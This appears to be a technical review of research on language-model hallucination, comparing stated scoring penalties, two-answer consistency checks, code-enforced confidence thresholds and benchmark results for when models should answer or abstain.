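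Take a finite set of plausible texts, where V is the set of valid ones and E the set of errors. The judging test draws half of its examples from the error-free training distribution and half uniformly at random from E. The model acts as judge by accepting a text if it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to the accepted texts as a group and the share of the training distribution that they make up.

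The factor of two arises because valid texts and errors each make up half of the test. An error that the model wrongly accepts has weight 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that weight. Valid texts that the model wrongly rejects also have twice as much weight in the training data as in the test. If δ is small, the model generates low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training data. Valid low-probability texts can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, so the rest of its low-probability output must be errors.

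Birthdays fit these conditions well. In a fixed date format, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and an abstention. If the model misjudges 20% of the test and δ is 0, at least 39% of its answers are wrong. For facts with no pattern to learn, a related theorem gives an error rate of roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once, which is the Good–Turing estimate again.

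The bound is informative only when errors far outnumber valid texts and δ is small. A small δ is a weak form of calibration that concerns a single cut-off, and it doesn't make a model's stated confidence reliable. The theorem is also compatible with guardrails, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors and have a large δ. OpenAI's web summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

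### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but tests have usually applied them only at the scoring stage, when the model can't take them into account. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. With a closed rubric, the model sees only the question and has to infer the penalty for a wrong answer.

The prompt can state the rule as a penalty for errors or as an equivalent reward for abstaining. For example, 75% credit for abstaining is equivalent to L = 3. The experiment used the reward wording, which the team considered easier to understand. A small trial of the penalty wording suggested similar performance. The published scores use the penalty scale. For L = 0, the prompt tells the model to make its best guess.

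Developers can ask the same questions at several penalties to see whether the model adjusts. Kalai and colleagues found that, with one exception, the four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though this doesn't show that they abstained at the right point.

### The two-answer check

The check adds two steps to an ordinary question:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
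2. A new prompt gives the same model the question and both answers, and asks whether they are consistent.
3. If the model outputs 1, code returns the first answer. If it outputs 0, code returns "I don't know".

The two-answer check takes three calls instead of one, although the two answers can run in parallel. *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the paper's code, lists a total cost of $2,778.56 for the study, including $158.01 for grading by GPT-4.1. Each model answered the 4,326 questions under five prompts, one without a rubric and four with stated thresholds. Dividing each model's bill across these runs gives about 0.7 cents per checked answer for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.4 cents for Grok 4, after some savings from caching.

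Agreement between two answers is a very coarse confidence score. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 80% of the time and otherwise picks a different wrong answer each time. With a reliable judge, the check shows the correct answer in 64% of attempts and almost never shows a wrong one, but it withholds a fifth of the correct answers. If the model has instead learned a mistake and repeats it 90% of the time, both answers contain the mistake in 81% of attempts, and the check shows it.

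When the rule is stated and L = 0, abstaining is pointless, so the judging prompt instead has the model choose the better of its two answers, and code returns that one.

### What happened to the scores

Kalai and colleagues ran the experiment in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The paper names GPT-5, but the code guide lists GPT-5.2. All models ran at default settings, so the scores do not rank them fairly. The score without the check is the average over the two answers that the check compares. Each cell below gives the score without the check, then with it.

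| Model | No rubric, L = 0 | No rubric, L = 1 | Stated rule, L = 0 | Stated rule, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no rubric, the check lowers every model's accuracy and raises every model's score at L = 1. Both columns come from the same answers, scored twice, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, this is 0.71 − 0.43 = 0.28 without the check and 0.61 − 0.52 = 0.09 with it. The same subtraction works for the other models, give or take a point or two of rounding:

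| Model (no rubric) | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Check pays above L = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 99% → 70% | 28% → 13% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 93% → 56% | 47% → 25% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 96% → 51% | 49% → 29% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 67% → 54% | 45% → 37% | 0.3 |

The two-answer check stopped about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and about a third of those from Claude. Claude already declined a third of the questions without being prompted to, which may have removed many of the errors that are easiest to catch.

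The same guardrail can lower one score and raise another because it stops both errors and correct answers. Adding it changes the score by L times the share of errors stopped, minus the share of correct answers lost. From these counts, the change for Gemini is 0.19L − 0.10, or −0.10 at L = 0 and +0.09 at L = 1. At L = 0 the score is accuracy, which falls when correct answers are lost but doesn't rise when errors are stopped.

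The gains at L = 0 with a stated rule come from choosing the better of two answers, not from abstaining. They still show that a system told the penalty for errors can turn its guardrail off when that penalty is zero, so it doesn't have to give up accuracy on ordinary tests to abstain elsewhere.

At L = 1, the stated rule alone raises scores by 0.03 to 0.20 and adds only a few words to the prompt. The check alone raises them by 0.07 to 0.23 and takes two extra calls. Gemini and GPT-5 gain more from the check, while Grok and Claude gain about the same from either, and every model scores highest with both.

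At the higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, all four models score below zero without the check, even with the rule stated. They would do better by always answering "I don't know", which scores zero. Kalai and colleagues describe this as strong overconfidence. The check raises the scores at these penalties too, but a guardrail beats constant abstention only if the share of shown answers that are correct exceeds t. With the check and no rubric, that share is about 87% for Gemini, 75% for GPT-5, 71% for Grok and 63% for Claude. At L = 3, where t is 75%, Gemini would score about 0.34 points per question, GPT-5 would roughly break even and the other two would lose points. At L = 9, all four would do worse than constant abstention. Stating the penalty should improve these results somewhat, since the models then decline more questions themselves.

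The experiment doesn't compare the check with other guardrails at matched coverage, so it can't establish whether two extra calls are a better use of compute than, say, a threshold on token probabilities. The only way to adjust the check for a higher penalty is to reword the prompt. The team chose the check for its simplicity and notes that some other methods are more effective or efficient.

Kalai and colleagues name two limits of open rubrics. The first is that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so questions without one are closer to everyday use. A company can write a penalty into its own prompts, but it then applies the same penalty to users with different stakes. The second is that the grading is deliberately simple, counting every response as right, wrong or an abstention. A reply such as "I would guess 1912, but check this" doesn't fit any of these well, though it would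 be more useful to many users than an abstention.

### Newer models on a test that penalises errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark with a fixed penalty for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the L = 1 score multiplied by 100. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero in late 2025, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13.

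In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AA-Omniscience questions that were public or had become too easy, and corrected faulty ones. The new version has 3,000 private questions, which models answer without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Most models score lower on it than on the original, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page showed Gemini 4 Carbon in the lead with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

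The page also reports a hallucination rate, which has an unusual definition:

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It differs from selective risk because its denominator leaves out correct answers. The table compares two guardrails on the earlier example of 100 questions, with 60 correct and 40 wrong candidate answers. One guardrail shows 45 correct and 5 wrong answers, and the other withholds a random half of the candidates. The last column uses the weights from the company's overall Intelligence Index, which gives 10 points for accuracy and 5 for 1 minus the hallucination rate.

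| | Selective risk | Hallucination rate | Net score | Index points (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 40% | 100% | 20 | 6.0 |
| Guardrail | 10% | 9% | 40 | 9.0 |
| Random half withheld | 40% | 29% | 10 | 6.6 |

Abstaining at random cuts the hallucination rate from 100% to 29% and slightly raises the index points, although the remaining answers are no more reliable. The index gives credit for abstaining, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend for leading benchmarks. The hallucination rate alone doesn't show whether a model declines the right questions. The net score is safer to rely on here because it falls under random abstention.

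Two of the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, reach similar net scores with very different error rates. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it answers about 22% of questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which together imply that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

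| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score (L = 1) | At L = 3 | At L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | about 45 | about 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | about 2 | about −130 |

If the answers stayed the same at higher penalties, Gemini 4 Carbon would score better than always abstaining even at L = 9. None of the four models in the SimpleQA experiment did so without the two-answer check, but the questions differ, so this is only a rough comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 would score about the same as always abstaining at L = 3, and an outside guardrail could still improve its score a lot by stopping some of its errors.

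OpenAI's newest models also guess often. On the same test, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort setting. Astra has the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate at the start of November, at 4%.

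## Models that ignore large penalties, and a rule applied from outside

The SimpleQA experiment stopped at a penalty of 9, where all four models would have scored higher by never answering. Wang and colleagues tested penalties up to 100 with RiskEval, which records a model's stated confidence and its decision to answer or abstain.

The study tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on three benchmarks of very different difficulty: GSM8K (school maths problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam. It used all of GPQA Diamond, and 128 questions per penalty from each of the other two. The prompt gives the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and asks for an answer and a numerical confidence. It doesn't give the confidence threshold for answering, so the model has to work out that the threshold is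 9% when the penalty is 0.1 and 99% when the penalty is 100.

### Consistency and regret on one question

RiskEval uses two measures to evaluate the decisions. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model's decision matches the threshold rule applied to its stated confidence. Normalised regret is the expected loss from breaking the rule, divided by 1 + L so that values can be compared across penalties.

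Suppose a model faces a penalty of 9, states a confidence of 0.8 and answers. The threshold is 0.9, so the model should have abstained, and its decision is inconsistent. By the model's own estimate, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, compared with 0 for abstaining. The regret is 1 point and the normalised regret is 1/10 = 0.1, which is also the distance between 0.8 and 0.9. At a penalty of 3, the same decision would be consistent, because 0.8 is above the threshold of 0.75.

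Neither measure depends on whether the answer is right. If the model had stated a confidence of 0.95, answering would have been consistent and free of regret even if the answer was wrong, so an overconfident model can look rational. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, Qwen3-Next-Thinking had the lowest normalised regret of the ten models (0.025), yet its average stated confidence was 0.94 and it answered at least 79% of the questions incorrectly.

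### What changed as the penalty rose

Stated confidence stayed flat on all three tests as the penalty changed, as it should, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But abstention rates also barely changed. A model that followed the rule would answer nearly everything at a penalty of 0.1 and almost nothing on Humanity's Last Exam at 100. At penalties of 10 or more, the models' decisions on that test matched the rule on 12% to 62% of questions.

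Wang and colleagues then added an instruction to abstain if the stated confidence was too low. Abstention, regret and consistency barely changed. They conclude that simple prompt changes can't easily override the models' tendency to answer.

That conclusion rests on two wordings, and wording can matter a lot. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 27B to answer only above a certain confidence. The model abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%, and on only 34% above that. They then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, the model abstained on more than 80% of questions when the required confidence was 100%.

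### Applying the threshold in code

Wang and colleagues fix this by using code instead of the model to decide whether to show an answer. The code calculates the threshold L/(1 + L) from the known penalty L and shows the answer only if the model's stated confidence reaches it. This needs no further call to the model.

The table gives their results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + L. A model that always abstains scores 0, a perfect model scores at most 0.09, and a model that gets everything wrong scores close to −1.

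| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Score, model decides | Score, code decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.76 | 0.47 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.74 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 0.84 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
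| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.77 | 0.79 | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 0.94 | 0.82 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The rule improves every score, often by a lot, but all of them remain below zero, so an operator facing these penalties would have done better not to use the models at all. Dividing by 1 + L also makes the remaining losses look small. A score of −0.169 corresponds to a loss of 1.9 points per question at a penalty of 10 and 17 points at a penalty of 100.

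The calibration error explains most of this. To calculate it, Wang and colleagues sort answers into ten groups by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Gemini-3-Flash's error of 0.50, with an average confidence of 0.89, implies that only about 39% of its answers were right. At a penalty of 10, the code keeps every answer with a stated confidence of 0.91 or more, and the system breaks even on these only if at least 91% are right. The repaired score implies that the system still answered at least 17% of all questions wrongly.

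GPT-5-nano has the best repaired score mainly because its stated confidence is low. Its confidence averages 0.51, so few of its answers reach the 0.91 threshold and the code withholds nearly all of them. The same thing happened on GPQA Diamond, where the rule reversed 99.5% of its decisions and raised its score from −0.274 to 0. On GSM8K, the rule lowered its score at high penalties from 0.005 to 0.002 by withholding correct answers. More than 90% of its answers there were right, but its stated confidence averaged 0.81.

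The gains on Humanity's Last Exam show that the models answer far too often. Wang and colleagues take them as confirmation that the models have useful confidence signals and fail to act on them, but the gains don't show this, because abstaining on every question, regardless of confidence, would have gained more for all ten models. Confidence is useful if it ranks right answers above wrong ones, and on this test that varies by model. When Wang and colleagues discarded Gemini-3-Flash's least confident answers step by step, its accuracy averaged 53% over the whole process, well above its starting level of about 39%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average was 5%, no better than its starting level of about 7%.

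The claim is better supported on easier questions. On GPQA Diamond, Gemini-3-Flash had a calibration error of 0.06. Averaged over all penalties, the rule improved every model's score on that test, and nine of the ten resulting scores were clearly positive. At penalties of 10 or more, though, only three were above zero, and none exceeded 0.007.

Wang and colleagues used the models' stated confidence without adjusting it. Recalibrating it on questions with known answers is an obvious next step. On Humanity's Last Exam, this would lower most confidence scores to far below 0.91, so the code would withhold almost every answer, which is the right decision for these models at these penalties.

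### Penalties on medical and science exams

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran a similar sweep with 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They used penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100, plus a prompt with no penalty, and told the models to maximise their expected score. They present the sweep as motivation for a training method, Reinforced Hesitation.

On GSM8K, abstention stayed close to zero at every penalty. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams, "I don't know" was listed as a fifth option. No model chose it in about 70,000 answers. Error rates on MedQA ranged from 6% to 36%. With a penalty of L points per error, a model that is wrong 6% of the time and never abstains averages 0.94 − 0.06L points per question, which is negative when L exceeds about 16. At a penalty of 100, it loses about 5 points per question.

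GPQA was an exception. On its full set of 448 questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 2% to 11%. Stated penalties can therefore affect whether models answer, at least on questions that are hard for them. The effect was far too small, since at a penalty of 100 a model should answer only when it is about 99% confident, and the models' accuracy without a penalty ranged from 24% to 74%.

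Models sometimes consider abstaining in their written reasoning and then answer anyway. DeepSeek-V3 did this on a GSM8K question about two salaries that "increased simultaneously", with a penalty of 5. It noted that the question didn't give the second increase, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and then answered 99,076.92. Mohamadi and colleagues count this as wrong, but it is the correct total if both salaries rose by 40%, a natural reading of the question. The example shows a model answering despite its stated doubts, but it's poor evidence that those doubts were justified.

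### Answering, estimating and deciding separately

To follow the rule, a model must answer the question, estimate its chance of being right, and weigh that chance against the penalty. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, suspected that models can do the weighing but fail to when they have to do all three at once.

They tested this with a pure gamble, in which the model chooses one of four boxes, one of which holds a prize, or declines to play. When a win earned nothing and a loss cost a point, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time, so they can do the arithmetic of the gamble, at least when the odds are obvious. On GPQA questions with the same payoffs, where answering can never help, the same models declined only 6% to 42% of the time.

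Wu and colleagues compared four prompting methods on six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first just asks the question. The second also states the scoring and lets the model refuse. The third lists the three skills as steps in a single prompt. The fourth, prompt chaining, uses three separate calls. The model first answers a prompt that doesn't mention penalties, then estimates the probability that its answer is correct, and finally decides whether to submit it, given that estimate and the scoring. The table gives the average points per question at a penalty of 8.

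| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU (academic subjects) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Points stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Three separate calls | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

The models refused more often as the penalty rose, but stating the points improved their scores only slightly. Listing the steps in one prompt was no better. Splitting the steps into separate calls helped much more, including for two reasoning models that Wu and colleagues tested on GPQA. At a penalty of 8, o3-mini scored −1.74 with the points stated and −0.52 with separate calls, while DeepSeek-R1 improved from −1.41 to −0.23.

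These are large gains, but most of the scores are still negative. On GPQA at a penalty of 8, all six 2024 models did worse with separate calls than they would have by always refusing. On MedQA, however, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 0.48 and 0.32 points per question.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to explicit expected-value calculations, which were much more common with separate calls. On MedQA, the share of GPT-4o's responses that included one rose from 0.3% to 92%. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini calculated expected values in only 1.5% of its MedQA responses and still improved from −0.84 to −0.08. Asking for the decision separately may itself make a model more cautious.

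Poor confidence estimates limit this method just as they limit the rule in code. On GPQA, GPT-4o with separate calls scored −1.12 at a penalty of 4 but −0.05 at a penalty of 8. A higher penalty should not raise a good decision-maker's score. GPT-4o's score probably rose because it gave many answers a confidence between 0.80 and 0.89, the thresholds for the two penalties. It submitted these answers at the lower penalty, where too many were wrong, and withheld them at the higher one.

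When Wu and colleagues passed only the answer's letter to the confidence step, without the reasoning behind it, calibration on MMLU improved, and the final score improved in 10 of 12 comparisons. A plausible explanation is that a fluent argument makes a wrong answer look more convincing.

The extra caution lowers scores when the penalty for errors is small. With 8 points for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, L is 0.125 and even a random guess among four options gains points on average. Separate calls still led to some refusals, which lowered the average GPQA score from 0.41 to 0.36 (1 is perfect). Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse in such cases. Code that applies the formula would handle this automatically and could replace the third call.

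### Why a model reports doubt and still answers

Mohamadi and colleagues blame training. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers typically rewards guessing, as do the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. This explains well why models generally tend to answer, but it doesn't explain how a model can produce a low confidence score and still answer.

Models may use their confidence but compare it with a cut-off that ignores the penalty. Kumaran and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-4o, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice. They first made the model answer every question and measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option. Then they let it abstain, advising it to play safe but stating no penalty. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, mostly those on which its confidence had been lower. It was equally likely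 to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

This was not an effective guardrail. GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, but its accuracy rose only from 64% on all questions to 69% on those it answered. Its token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.90 on similar questions. Code that applied a threshold to those probabilities would probably have stopped more errors while answering the same share of questions.

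Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether confidence causes abstention. They measured the difference between Gemma 3 27B's internal activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to the model's activations on new questions. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain on 66.5% of questions, and pushing towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%. This is strong evidence that something in those activations controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the added difference could partly represent a tendency to abstain.

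These results are compatible with RiskEval. A model can abstain more on questions where it is less confident and still fail to raise its cut-off when the penalty goes up.

Another possibility is that the stated number comes too late to influence the decision. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes experiments on Gemma 3 27B that disrupt the model's processing of its answer and then restore activations one text position at a time. Restoring them just after the answer partly recovered the original stated confidence, which suggests that the model forms a judgement there and retrieves it when asked for a number. RiskEval's prompt asks for the answer first and the confidence second, so a judgement formed this way would come after the model had answered or abstained, unless it had reasoned about its confidence beforehand. Prompt chaining avoids this problem because the decision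 comes last.

A separate mechanism may also inflate the stated confidence itself. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly and replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one. In many cases the stated confidence dropped sharply, so in those cases the models were more confident in their own wrong answers than in the correct ones. The researchers traced the difference to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components removed about three quarters of the models' preference for high confidence numbers over low ones.

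Adjusting ten of these components while the model runs cut the calibration error on PopQA from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama-3.2-3B. This leaves the weights unchanged and could give an enforced threshold much more accurate confidence scores. But it requires access to the activations, and a low calibration error doesn't guarantee that correct answers score higher than wrong ones.

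Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the decision to answer or abstain inside ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the model wrote its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to start an answer with its strongest tendency to start a reply such as "I don't know". The stronger tendency matched what the model went on to do in 98% of cases. On questions with no supported answer, the tendency to answer was still stronger 27% of the time.

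A small share of components, typically about 5%, accounted for this balance. Those in earlier layers built up a push towards answering, and those in later layers pushed back, often too weakly to reverse it. Amplifying the later components, even to 1,000 times their normal strength, barely changed how often the models answered unanswerable questions. But a small classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the activity of all these components made the right decision 12 percentage points more often than the models did, and wrongly abstained less than half as often. Their study used unanswerable questions without penalties, so it applies to RiskEval's results only by analogy. Still, their findings suggest that a model can contain better information about when to abstain than its decisions reflect.

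## Whether models follow a stated threshold or only the offer to abstain

In the SimpleQA experiment, frontier models mostly abstained more as the stated threshold rose, while the models in RiskEval barely reacted to a rising penalty. A prompt that states a threshold also tells the model that it may abstain, so a change in abstention could be a response to that permission and not to the number. Moon designed an experiment to separate the two effects.

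### Three requirements and two checks

Moon counts a model as following a threshold if it answers exactly when its own probability of being correct is above the threshold. Following the threshold helps only if the model is allowed to abstain, compares the threshold with a probability of being correct, and has a usable estimate of that probability.

A model's confidence can't be observed directly, but its replies can be checked for consistency with the stated threshold. If a model follows the threshold, and the stated value doesn't change its confidence, raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions. Coverage can't rise, and a question the model declined at 0.5 can't get an answer at 0.9. A model that always abstains also passes both checks, so passing them doesn't prove that a model follows the threshold.

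Moon tested 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from four families: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Each family had one checkpoint from each of three stages of training after pretraining. Half of the 1,000 short-answer questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The prompt used Kalai and colleagues' wording, which tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below t and gives t points for abstaining.

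Some prompts included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." On 500 of the questions, Moon tested prompts with and without this line, each with no rule and with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Eight other open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters answered the same 500 questions. Another language model graded the replies and agreed with hand-checked labels on 97% of a random sample.

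### The line matters and the number doesn't

The table gives the percentage of questions on which the models abstained.

| Model | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line, t = 0.5 | Line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 12 | 80 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 53 | 59 | 53 | 88 | 92 |
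| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 |

At t = 0.75, the line raised average abstention in the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise abstention. Stating a rule did have an effect, because abstention without the line was 4% with no rule in the prompt and 20% with the rule at t = 0.75, but the models reacted about equally to any threshold.

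The flat result with the line could be a ceiling effect, because an abstention rate of 93% leaves little room to rise. Moon responds that four of the other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

The 12 checkpoints also failed the second check. On average, they made decisions that no fixed belief could produce on 13.5% of questions without the line, such as abstaining at a threshold of 0.75 but answering at 0.9. The share ranged from 1.4% to 40.1%, with the three OLMo 3 checkpoints at 30% or more and the rest below 9%. Some of these reversals may be noise, since a small change in the prompt can tip a borderline decision. Stating a threshold might also change the model's beliefs. An operator can run the same check without labelled answers by asking a few hundred questions at two thresholds and counting the reversals.

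With the line, reversals were much rarer, at 0.2% to 7.6% of questions. A model would behave this way if it followed the rule but believed that almost none of its answers had an even chance of being right, since it should then decline almost everything at thresholds of 0.5 and above. The final OLMo 3 model declined 483 of 500 questions at t = 0.5, and its best guesses on those were right 32% of the time. Flat abstention with the line is therefore consistent with following the rule only if the model greatly underestimated its chance of being right on many of the questions.

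Other wording changes also had large effects. At t = 0.75 without the "I abstain" line, stating the rule as a penalty of 3 points led to 24% abstention, and two paraphrases of the threshold led to 35% and 10%. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention to 9%. A sentence that gave no threshold and told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know raised abstention to 55%. The "I abstain" line both names a way to decline and restricts the format of the reply. Asking for brevity alone reduced abstention, so the line probably raises it by naming a way to decline.

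### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no usable estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Moon tested this by supplying one. Each prompt contained the model's own answer to one of 50 questions, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the rule. The model then had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain.

Raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 should change whether the model answers when the supplied probability is between 60% and 85%, but not when it is 20%, 40% or 95%. Moon's measure is the drop in the probability of answering in the first group minus the drop in the second. It is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

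This measure is strict, because a model with correct cut-offs can score 0.22 if it switches gradually between answering and abstaining, and only 0.05 if it switches even more gradually. But the models' cut-offs were also wrong. When t rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the supplied probability at which the final OLMo 3 model was equally likely to answer or abstain rose only from 55% to 68%. For the final Tulu 3 model, it fell from about 11% to 5%.

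Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 seem to have partly discounted the probability in the prompt, since their decisions depended about as much on P(True), their own check of the answer. When Moon removed the question and answer and posed the same choice in the abstract, the average rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. Wu and colleagues similarly found that models handle a pure gamble better than a gamble on their own answer.

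Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better with their own answers in view, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, though on only 20 questions. Yet on ordinary questions with the "I abstain" line, the same rise in t increased their abstention by only about 3 points. A model that can compare a probability with a threshold may therefore not do so when it isn't given the probability.

The checkpoints' stated confidence was only weakly related to whether they answered. Eight of the 12 stated a confidence of 0.9 or more for at least 93% of their answers. The checkpoints answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.

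### The same threshold in code

Moon also enforced the threshold with code outside the model. The model first answered every question under an instruction never to abstain, and was right on 47%. The code then obtained P(True) for each answer, recalibrated it, and showed the answer only if the recalibrated score exceeded t. The recalibration used isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. Moon fitted it on four fifths of the 500 questions and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until every question had a recalibrated score.

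The table compares this guardrail with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The shares of errors stopped and correct answers lost are estimates from coverage and accuracy. The last column gives points per question with a penalty of L = t/(1 − t).

| t | Guardrail | Coverage | Correct among shown | Errors stopped | Correct answers lost | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "I abstain" line | 7% | 82% | 98% | 88% | 0.05 |
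| 0.5 | P(True) in code | 46% | 71% | 75% | 31% | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | "I abstain" line | 9% | 84% | 97% | 84% | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | P(True) in code | 17% | 82% | 94% | 71% | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | "I abstain" line | 8% | 81% | 97% | 86% | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | P(True) in code | 4% | 89% | 99% | 92% | 0.01 |

Enforcing the threshold in code necessarily reduces coverage as t rises, while the line gives nearly the same coverage at every threshold. At t = 0.5, the code produces a clear gain, which appeared in all 12 checkpoints. At 0.75, the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. At 0.9, the code is slightly ahead, but regrading about three replies per checkpoint would erase the difference.

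The advantage at 0.5 seems to come from answering more questions, because the two guardrails select answers about equally well. When Moon took the same number of answers as the line had let through, picking those with the highest P(True), accuracy was only 2 to 4 points higher, and the uncertainty range for the difference included zero at every threshold. The line selects fairly good answers, but an operator can't adjust how many it lets through.

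Recalibration is essential here. At t = 0.75, a threshold on raw P(True) lost 0.4 points per question, compared with 0 for always abstaining.

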